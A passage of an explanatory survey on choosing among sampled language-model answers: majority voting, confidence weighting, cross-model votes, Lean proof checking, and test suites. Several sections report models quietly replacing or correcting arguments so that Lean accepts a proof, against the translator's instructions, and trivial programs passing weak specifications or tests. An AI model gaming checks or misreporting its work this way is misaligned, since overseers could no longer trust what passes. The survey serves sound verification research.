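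When all 40 samples come from one model, a majority vote removes the model's random errors but keeps the ones it makes consistently. This is why majority-vote accuracy on MATH stayed near 43% while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reached 98%.

Bahuguna measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. The wrong options are designed to look plausible, so a model's errors tend to fall on the same one. Two small models answered each question 64 times:

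| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowers the chance of a correct answer | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered the chance of success on most questions but raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting can lower the success rate by at most 10 percentage points on a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time, but can raise it by as much as 60 points on one where the correct answer is the most common, at 40% of samples.

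Voting is therefore still the better choice here for someone who cares only about the total score. The losses matter more to someone with a single hard question, because voting helps on a few such questions and hurts on many, and they can't tell which kind theirs is. Llama's result is weaker evidence than Qwen's, since Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

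Choosing the best number of votes separately for each question could have raised accuracy to as much as 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. That choice requires knowing the correct answers, and Bahuguna estimates that these figures overstate the achievable gain by several points. Two low-compute rules for deciding when to vote, one based on early agreement and the other on the model's uncertainty about each token, achieved almost none of the possible gain over voting on every question.

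### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Many newer models produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem with Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a reasoning chain using the same weights.

The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, and four other models for comparison. Each of the eight configurations generated eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, for a total of 74,944 samples.

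Althoubi measured how strongly the wrong answers to a question cluster. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the *collision index* is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. If five wrong samples give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. It is 1 if all five agree and 0 if all five differ. A high index is bad for voting because the wrong votes are concentrated on one answer instead of spread over many, so a correct answer with only a few votes is more likely to lose.

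The index was higher with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition problems) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
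| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all ten would show an increase only once in 1,024 experiments. The comparisons are not fully independent, since they involve only two sets of weights, and some of the individual differences could be due to chance. The strongest evidence is that both model sizes showed the increase on every benchmark.

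The model made far fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the averages in the two modes cover different questions. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 25 questions with reasoning and on 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the ten comparisons using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such questions. In the other nine, the index was again higher with reasoning, by a median of 0.124.

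The 8B model also gave fewer different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on (339) than with it off (522). Althoubi treats this as further evidence of lost diversity, but some of the drop must come from the model making fewer mistakes.

Reasoning should make voting less useful if it concentrates the errors, but it also reduces the share of questions where this matters. The spread of wrong answers matters mainly when fewer than half of the samples are correct. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of such questions fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. For the 8B model, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME and from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA Diamond.

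The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one added an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning configurations and 3.5 points for the four without reasoning. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in each group. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting removed 16% of errors with reasoning and 9% without it.

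Althoubi also looked at questions where some samples, but fewer than half, were correct. The vote returned the correct answer on 9.8% of these questions for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. A lower rate for the reasoning models would be expected if concentrated errors hurt voting, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

A single sample with reasoning can also use computing time better than many samples without it. Qwen3-8B solved 94.8% of MATH-500 with one reasoning sample, which averaged 5,251 tokens. With a majority vote over eight samples without reasoning, it solved 89.4% and used an estimated 9,600 tokens per problem.

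### Weighting votes by confidence

If the majority is sometimes wrong, one might give more weight to the samples in which the model seems more confident. A weighted vote returns

â = arg max_a Σ_i w_i · 1(a_i = a)

where w_i could be the probability the model assigned to the text of chain i. Wang and colleagues tried this with PaLM-540B on GSM8K and got 74.1% after adjusting for the length of the chains, about the same as the plain vote's 74.4%. The adjusted probabilities were so similar from chain to chain that the weights hardly mattered. Without the adjustment, accuracy fell to 59.9%.

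Althoubi tested the idea much more widely, using seven methods on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. Six methods weighted the votes using signals such as token probabilities, the length of the chain and the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six. No combination beat the plain vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly fourteen expected by chance alone.

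The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The experiment makes a large benefit from weighting unlikely for models like these, but with so few differences it can't rule out a small one. It also didn't test discarding low-confidence samples before the vote.

A confidence signal can improve a vote only if it separates right from wrong answers to the *same* question. Bahuguna tested one such signal, the gap between the log-probability of the option letter the model chose and that of its next choice. Across the whole benchmark, the gap was wide in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones, but this difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples within each question.

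Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favoured its chosen letter over the next most likely option by odds of at least 780 million to one when it wrote the answer. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, so the letter's probability shows how firmly the reasoning led to that answer, whether or not it is right.

A signal's meaning can even change within one model. In the rule Althoubi fitted to Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability counted in favour of a sample when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. A weight tuned in one mode could therefore make selection worse in the other.

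Taubenfeld and colleagues, who proposed Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency in 2025, had more success when they tested whether their signals could distinguish answers to the same question. Bahuguna notes that all of the signals could. The value of a weighted vote therefore seems to depend on the signal and the model, which is a reason to compare it with a plain count before using it.

### Votes across different models

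Samples from one model share its misconceptions, but polling several models can still do worse than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

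The paper attributes the poor result to these shared mistakes, but weaker models can also lower the result when the models' errors are independent. For example, if three such models are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, their majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the first model alone. However, identifying the best model requires some questions with known answers.

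Shared mistakes also appear in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and pairwise correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

(1 + (n − 1) · r) / n

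With three forecasters, 85% of the variance remains for r = 0.77 and 47% for r = 0.2. Averaging the three models would therefore remove only about 15% of the variance, while averaging three typical people would remove over half.

Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on questions that both got wrong. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

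Some results are more favourable to voting. *COMED* (Alballa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) polled three leading models on 160 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The vote was right on 25.6% of them and GPT-5.5 alone on 23.1%, a difference of only four questions that may be due to chance. Choosing one model for each subject, based on its record on other questions from the benchmark, did slightly better than the vote, at 26.9%.

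With a different set of models, voting scored much lower than a single model. Alballa and colleagues tested four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on questions chosen to suit medical models. The vote scored 43.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 59.5%.

These results suggest that polling different models is worth trying only if they are about equally accurate and tend to make different mistakes. A developer can check both conditions on a set of questions with known answers.

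### What agreement is still good for

Voting improves accuracy with little compute when wrong answers scatter, as they often do on questions with numerical answers. In Althoubi's experiment, the collision index was lowest on AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Voting over eight samples raised the reasoning models' accuracy there by an average of 9.2 points. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has only three wrong options, it added 5.3 points.

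A system can also use the leading answer's share of the votes to decide when to abstain or ask a person. Wang and colleagues found that this share was closely related to accuracy on GSM8K. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on harder questions with 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. Answers with more agreement were more often correct in every setting, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

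On GPQA Diamond, abstaining whenever fewer than 80% of the samples agreed would have had these effects:

| Model | Correct, all questions | Questions still answered | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, abstaining on the 41% of questions where sampled answers agreed too little raised accuracy on the rest by 14 points. The same rule barely helped the full GPT-4.1. Its sampled answers agreed with each other most often, but 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

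The GPT-4.1 result probably doesn't apply directly to models that reason at length, because the participants didn't prompt for step-by-step reasoning. They also wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. But when Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions, GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's and no more accurate.

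Some of the agreement also arose because the models tended to favour options in certain positions. Shuffling the options between samples would spread these votes over different answers.

Althoubi reports more encouraging results, measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With reasoning on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 for Qwen3-8B and 0.939 for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, and 0.805 and 0.830, respectively, on the other benchmarks combined. All four scores were somewhat higher with reasoning off. Adding five other signals to agreement gave no average improvement on benchmarks other than the one used to fit the combination.

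Scores on GPQA Diamond were lower, from 0.605 to 0.800 across the eight configurations. Part of the reason is that a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy a, guessing succeeds with probability c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. It then knows a share k = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and no signal from its own output can have an AUROC above

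k/a + ½ · (1 − k) · c/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of these four-option questions correctly, so k is about 0.18 and the limit is 0.735. Its score of 0.605 is therefore not as poor as it looks, but this doesn't help a user who needs to know which answers to trust.

Agreement among samples is more reliable for flagging likely errors than for confirming correct answers. Alballa and colleagues drew several samples per question and found that accuracy dropped sharply when the samples disagreed, but that many errors remained even when they were unanimous. The level of agreement below which a model should abstain also differs between models. In Ding's data, answers with at least 80% agreement were right 72% of the time for one model and 52% for another. Setting the threshold requires measuring how often each model is right at each level of agreement, using similar questions with known answers.

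## Checking proofs by machine

Even a unanimous vote can return a wrong answer, because voting counts final answers without checking the reasoning behind them. If a model writes its reasoning in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step. The examples here use Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems.

### A two-line example

A proof checker needs a formal statement and a candidate proof. Here are both in Lean:

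```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The top line gives the theorem's name and its statement, which is that for any natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), some number k satisfies n + n = 2k. In other words, doubling a natural number always gives an even number. The line below is the proof. It uses n itself as k, then applies a library theorem that 2 × n = n + n, with the two sides swapped.

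Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression that must have that type, much as a program may require some value to be a whole number. It checks a proof in three steps:

1. Lean fills in the details that the author left out. Longer proofs usually contain tactics, which are commands that search for missing steps.
2. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out the type of the completed expression from a fixed set of rules.
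3. The kernel compares that type with the statement and accepts the theorem if the two match.

If the candidate had proposed n + 1 as k, it would have needed a proof that n + n = 2(n + 1). The library theorem has a different type, so the kernel would have rejected the candidate. A buggy tactic or a strange proof from a model cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished expression.

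### Sampling until a proof passes

A proof checker accepts almost no false proofs of the formal statement, so the precision ceiling is close to 100% and a system can keep sampling until a proof passes. If a model proves a statement once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of finding a proof in 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. A majority vote would discard a correct candidate that rare, but with a proof checker there is no selection gap because any accepted proof will do.

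False negatives remain common. A model may fail to find a proof of a true statement, or the translation into Lean may leave out something the proof needs. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean step by step. Of the 1,020 correct steps that it translated faithfully, the tool marked 40 as wrong, sometimes because its prover found no proof and sometimes because the student hadn't given the dimensions of a matrix. Such failures add up over a whole proof. Of 56 fully correct proofs, the tool marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

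If the statement is false, no number of samples will produce a proof, so the system needs a limit on how many it draws. It can also look for a proof of the negation, which would show that the statement is false.

Lean can also choose among final answers. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, had a model answer each of 630 competition problems eight times. Another model translated the problem into a Lean statement with a slot for the answer, and a third tried to prove the statement with the slot filled. If Lean accepted no answer, the system took a majority vote. These are the results for the weakest of the models that supplied the answers, Qwen3.5-0.8B:

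| Selector | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| majority vote | 52.9% |
| proving each answer separately, then majority vote | 55.6% |
| one prover considering all answers together, then majority vote | 59.8% |

The prover in the last row could also propose its own answer, which helped because on a third of the problems none of the eight answers was correct. But a new answer could just restate the question. Asked for all real x with x² = 4, a prover could answer "the set of all x with x² = 4", and Lean would accept it. Lin and colleagues therefore allowed new answers only when all the original ones were whole numbers or decimals.

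### What people still have to trust

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July 2026 describe one that let a malicious program get any statement approved as a theorem, even a false one. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, didn't have this bug, but an attacker could have combined it with a separate bug in nanoda. Running several kernels on the same proof is still a good precaution, because a disagreement between them exposes a bug. Lean hosts a site where anyone can submit a new kernel for comparison.

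A proof may also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. A command lists the axioms behind any theorem, which matters because a file can declare any statement as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing that axiom.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by a software security company, shows how an extra axiom can lead to a contradiction. When a function that extracts part of a text was given a position far beyond the end of the text, its logical definition gave an empty result, but its compiled code returned the entire text. The tactic native_decide accepts the result of compiled code, so it could prove that the extracted text was not empty, while Lean's ordinary evaluation proved that it was. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's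 Last Theorem. The kernel worked as intended, and the axiom list showed an extra entry for the compiled result.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug that could make older versions of Lean report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked. It affected at least three proofs that the developers of the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had counted as successes.

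Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, guards against several of these problems. The user supplies a trusted file with the statement, a second file with the candidate's solution, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement using only those axioms, and can run nanoda as a second kernel. The kernel bug of July 2026 could get past Comparator as well, but exploiting it took a deliberate attack, and an honest mistake in a proof would be very unlikely to trigger it.

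### What models have proved in Lean

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents added a machine-checked proof. The work took just under two weeks and used about six billion tokens, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports 13 million lines of code and 30,300 intermediate theorems.

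In an accompanying document, Anthropic reports that people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Comparator confirmed that this line matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore read its one-line statement without reading the other 13 million lines.

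Formalisation used to need far more supervision. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised part of the theory of machine learning with an older Claude model. People designed the proofs and broke them into small lemmas, and the model wrote the Lean code. The 30,000 lines took about 500 hours of supervised work. The researchers also had to state conditions that textbooks leave out, such as those that make an integral well defined.

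Models now produce new theorems together with Lean proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an internal model's results on ten research problems. The tokens used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model formalised each one in Lean.

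On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A sign error invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

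It isn't clear whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so any code it accepted must have proved something else or taken a different route from the manuscript. If there was no code, the episode was an ordinary mistake in an unchecked paper.

Another major result with a Lean proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions can blow up in finite time, meaning a flow that starts out smooth can later stop being smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

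### From an informal claim to a formal statement

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. According to the Lean reference manual, this check is meaningful only if the statement has its intended meaning. A statement that has its intended meaning is called *faithful*. A reader can quickly confirm that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is faithful, because it is short and uses only elementary arithmetic. Many other statements are harder to check because they are longer or depend on many definitions.

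Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined problem sets that developers use to measure how well models write Lean proofs. They describe five steps, each with its own possible errors:

1. Someone writes the problem in ordinary language. It may be ambiguous or false. One problem in their survey gave the general solution of an equation with two variables swapped.
2. A person or model translates the problem into Lean. Most of the defects arise here.
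3. A model writes a candidate proof.
4. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof.
5. Other software counts the accepted proofs and reports a score.

The kernel covers only the fourth step. Some of the errors in translation come from Lean's arithmetic, which gives a result even where ordinary mathematics doesn't. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. Lean can therefore disprove the seemingly obvious statement that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n, because the left side is 0 + 1 when n = 0.

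Other translations contain conditions that nothing can satisfy. One problem was about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Its translation required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude zero, which trivially counts as a period. No sequence could meet this condition, so any conclusion followed and the proof was trivial.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such defects and ran them on 13 versions of five problem sets:

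| What the programs looked for | Findings |
|---|---|
| possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| subtraction of natural numbers that may stop at zero | 796 |
| square roots, logarithms and similar functions outside their usual range | 540 |
| whole-number division | 538 |
| axioms in the problem files | 199 |
| statements with a counterexample | 79 |
| all findings, including smaller categories | 4,833 |
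| findings with a mechanically certified defect | 398 |

Most findings are warnings, and some of the statements they flag are fine. The counts don't give an error rate, because the 13 versions include many copies of the same problems. Of the 398 certified defects, 208 come from one problem set, ProverBench, mainly because its files declared axioms.

Defects in problem statements can raise or lower a model's score. Two models proved none of 20 statements with certified defects, which were impossible to prove. After people corrected the statements, one model proved three and the other proved two. In another problem set, many of the faulty statements were easier than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the scores.

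A formal statement that is too weak is more dangerous for a selector than one that is impossible to prove, because it lets the system report success on a problem it hasn't solved, while an impossible one only wastes samples. This happened with Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version that was easier than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

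Models can help find unfaithful statements, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person would still need to review each one.

### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

Lean can confirm a theorem without confirming the paper that announced it. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code, which OpenAI had described as a formalisation of the paper's results. They found that the code had replaced two intermediate results with different ones. They don't dispute the main theorem and take no position on whether the paper's argument is correct.

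The paper and the Lean code differ in an estimate for the solution of a simpler equation. To bound the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation, while the Lean code uses m + 5. Both arguments use the Fourier series, which writes a function as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Solving the equation can enlarge each term by a factor of about 1 + |k|. The paper's four extra derivatives make up for this and leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, whose sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean code relies on a general lemma that leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, which requires one more derivative. Its estimate is weaker than the paper's, but evidently strong enough, since Lean accepts the final theorem.

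The other discrepancy is in a bound on the combined effect of pressure and velocity when comparing two possible solutions. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place. The two arguments use different inequalities, and the bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages and said they suspected a mistranslation. The model identified each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They then had to check the findings by hand in both the paper and the code, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

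They attribute the discrepancies to how models formalise proofs. A model uses the written argument as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. Success depends only on proving the theorem, so the model can repair or replace parts of the argument.

They show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When they asked the model to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

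The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with four derivatives should know that Lean hasn't checked it. The paper therefore needs the same review as any other.

### Translators that correct mistakes

Replacing a faulty argument is a more serious problem when the check is meant to find faults. A developer might translate each step of a model's reasoning into Lean and discard any chain with a step that Lean can't prove. If the translator quietly corrects wrong steps, faulty chains will pass.

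In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured what they call silent correction, in which a translator fixes an error in a mathematical statement while translating it into Lean. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a model alter each one slightly to make it wrong. They then translated both versions into Lean and tried to prove or disprove them. A proof of the altered version suggests that the translator changed its meaning.

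In one example, a step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 contained the correct value 45, and the alteration changed it to 51. The translator treated x as a real number in the correct step but as a natural number in the wrong one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise was impossible and the false conclusion became provable.

All four specialised translation models in the experiment often corrected errors. Those that did best on correct steps were also the most likely to repair wrong ones. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce Lean statements with correct proofs. Four larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors much less often.

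Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in their students' work, where human experts judged the translations. LeanSide translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, about 2%, and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, about 19%. The second rate comes from a small number of steps, but the gap is large. A common cause was a small slip, such as a missing transpose, that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean rejects even the statement of such a step, so the translator kept revising it until Lean accepted it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

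LeanSide also translates its Lean statements back into ordinary language and shows them to the student. The model that does this isn't given the student's text, so it can't just repeat it. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, but they agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. People can therefore catch many mistranslations without reading Lean, at least when they wrote the original step.

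### When two different answers both pass

Proof checking can reveal some formal statements that don't match the original problem. If a problem has only one correct answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. Lin and colleagues used this as a test.

In one example, some children share 12 candies and each gets four, so there are three children. The translation into Lean required only that the answer divide 12 and left out the four candies each, so Lean accepted a proof for 3 and another for 6.

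They applied the test to 626 problems with a single answer, using three openly available translation models. Each model translated every problem twice, once with the correct answer in the slot and once with a wrong one. Two provers then made ten attempts at each statement, with eight possible answers to choose from. They proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%. Because each problem has only one answer, at least 12% of the statements with a proved answer were unfaithful. With these translators, the precision ceiling for the original problem is therefore well below 100%, even though the kernel made no mistakes. For statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the test flagged 1.8% of the problems.

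To check the flags, Lin and colleagues added flags from further experiments, for a total of 225 flagged statements, or 6.1% of all statements. Two model judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, both classified 187 of them (83.1%) as unfaithful and 17 (7.6%) as faithful, and disagreed on the rest. When told that two answers had passed, both judges reclassified all 17 as unfaithful. They may have been following the hint, but the test doesn't depend on their verdicts. If the problem has only one answer, two accepted answers are enough to show that the statement is wrong.

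The test can't detect an unfaithful statement if the statement allows only one answer or if the prover finds only one of several possible proofs. The rates are therefore minimums.

### Proving that a program does what its specification requires

A proof checker can also verify programs. The formal statement is then a specification of what the program must do for every allowed input, so a proof covers all of these inputs, whereas a test case covers only one.

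Writing the specification is hard in itself. The experts who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise theirs many times before it matched the behaviour they wanted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who mention this case, warn that an error in a specification can be as dangerous as a bug in the program.

A proof also covers only what is in the specification. Suppose it shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 16 bytes when run in a single thread. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such inputs, far more than anyone could test. But the proof doesn't cover longer inputs or runs with several threads. It would also still hold if the program returned a wrong result without a memory error.

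A specification can leave out something essential, as a simple sorting task shows. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. This Lean code satisfies it:

```
def emptySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
theorem emptySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
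```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that no number in the output comes before a smaller one. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so a single library fact is a valid proof of the theorem, even though the program is useless.

A system that samples programs and proofs until something passes could easily end up with this one, because its proof is much shorter than a proof for a real sorting program. The specification never required the output to contain the same elements as the input. Several obvious ways to add this requirement are still too weak:

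| The output must be in order and … | A wrong program that still passes | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | returns an empty list | [] |
| have the same length as the input | returns a list of zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| contain every value in the input | removes duplicates | [1, 3] |
| have the same length and contain every value in the input | removes duplicates, then repeats the smallest value to fill the gap | [1, 1, 3] |
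| contain each value exactly as often as the input does | none | only [1, 3, 3] is allowed |

A developer can also use two different answers to show that a specification is incomplete. Sorting a list of numbers has only one correct result, so a specification that allows both [] and [1, 3, 3] for the same input must be incomplete. The developer can look for such pairs by running several candidate programs and comparing their outputs, as in behavioural clustering.

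Even the last specification doesn't require the program to be fast. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would satisfy it, although a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

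## What test suites miss

Few programs come with a formal specification, so a selector usually has to rely on test cases. This Python function is supposed to determine whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The leap-year function gives the right answer for the test years 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2000 (yes), but it also returns yes for 1900, which was not a leap year. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The test for 2000 doesn't catch the error because 2000 is divisible by 400.

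Three tests determine only three answers. There are 2³⁰⁰⁰ functions that answer yes or no for each year from 1 to 3000, and 2²⁹⁹⁷ of them pass all three tests. A thousand more tests would still leave 2¹⁹⁹⁷. Tests are still useful because no programmer or model would write most of these functions. A suite only has to separate correct programs from the wrong ones a model produces, although this becomes harder if training or repeated attempts fit the programs to the tests.

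### Four faults

A test suite can go wrong in four main ways:

- Missing cases: no test uses an input on which the program is wrong, such as 1900 for the function above. Wrong programs then pass.
- Weak limits on speed or memory: every input is small, so a program that would take hours on a large input also passes.
- Unstated details: a test requires something the task never mentions, so correct programs fail. One task asked for a date field in the web framework Django to stop crashing when someone entered a very large year. The test accepted only the exact text "0-0-0" as the result.
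- Unstable results: the same program passes on one run and fails on another. Brown and colleagues found two SWE-bench Lite issues about Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some candidates returned the items in whatever order Python produced, and passed only when that order happened to match the test.

### How often wrong programs pass

The AlphaCode developers checked their test data by hand. As well as the APPS programs described earlier, Li and colleagues examined 50 accepted programs from HumanEval and 50 each from two versions of CodeContests, their own set of contest problems. Each program solved a different problem, according to the tests:

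| Problems | Candidates per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 200 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

CodeContests includes extra tests made by altering existing inputs, for example by adding one to a number or swapping letters, which raised the average from about 12 tests per problem to 204. It also excludes problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all have the same expected output, since a program that always prints YES could otherwise pass.

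The 4% comes from only two programs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The programs also came from a fairly small model that made a great many attempts, which gives wrong programs more chances to pass. A single program from a strong model would be less likely to be a false positive.

Slow programs remained common, making up 42% of those accepted by the improved tests. Codeforces truncates test cases longer than about 400 characters, so the dataset lacks many of the large inputs that would expose slow programs, and changing a few characters in short inputs doesn't supply them.

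Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, expanded HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764.1. For each task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs, and a program altered them to produce about 1,000 more. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Several experiments described earlier use this stricter benchmark, called HumanEval+.

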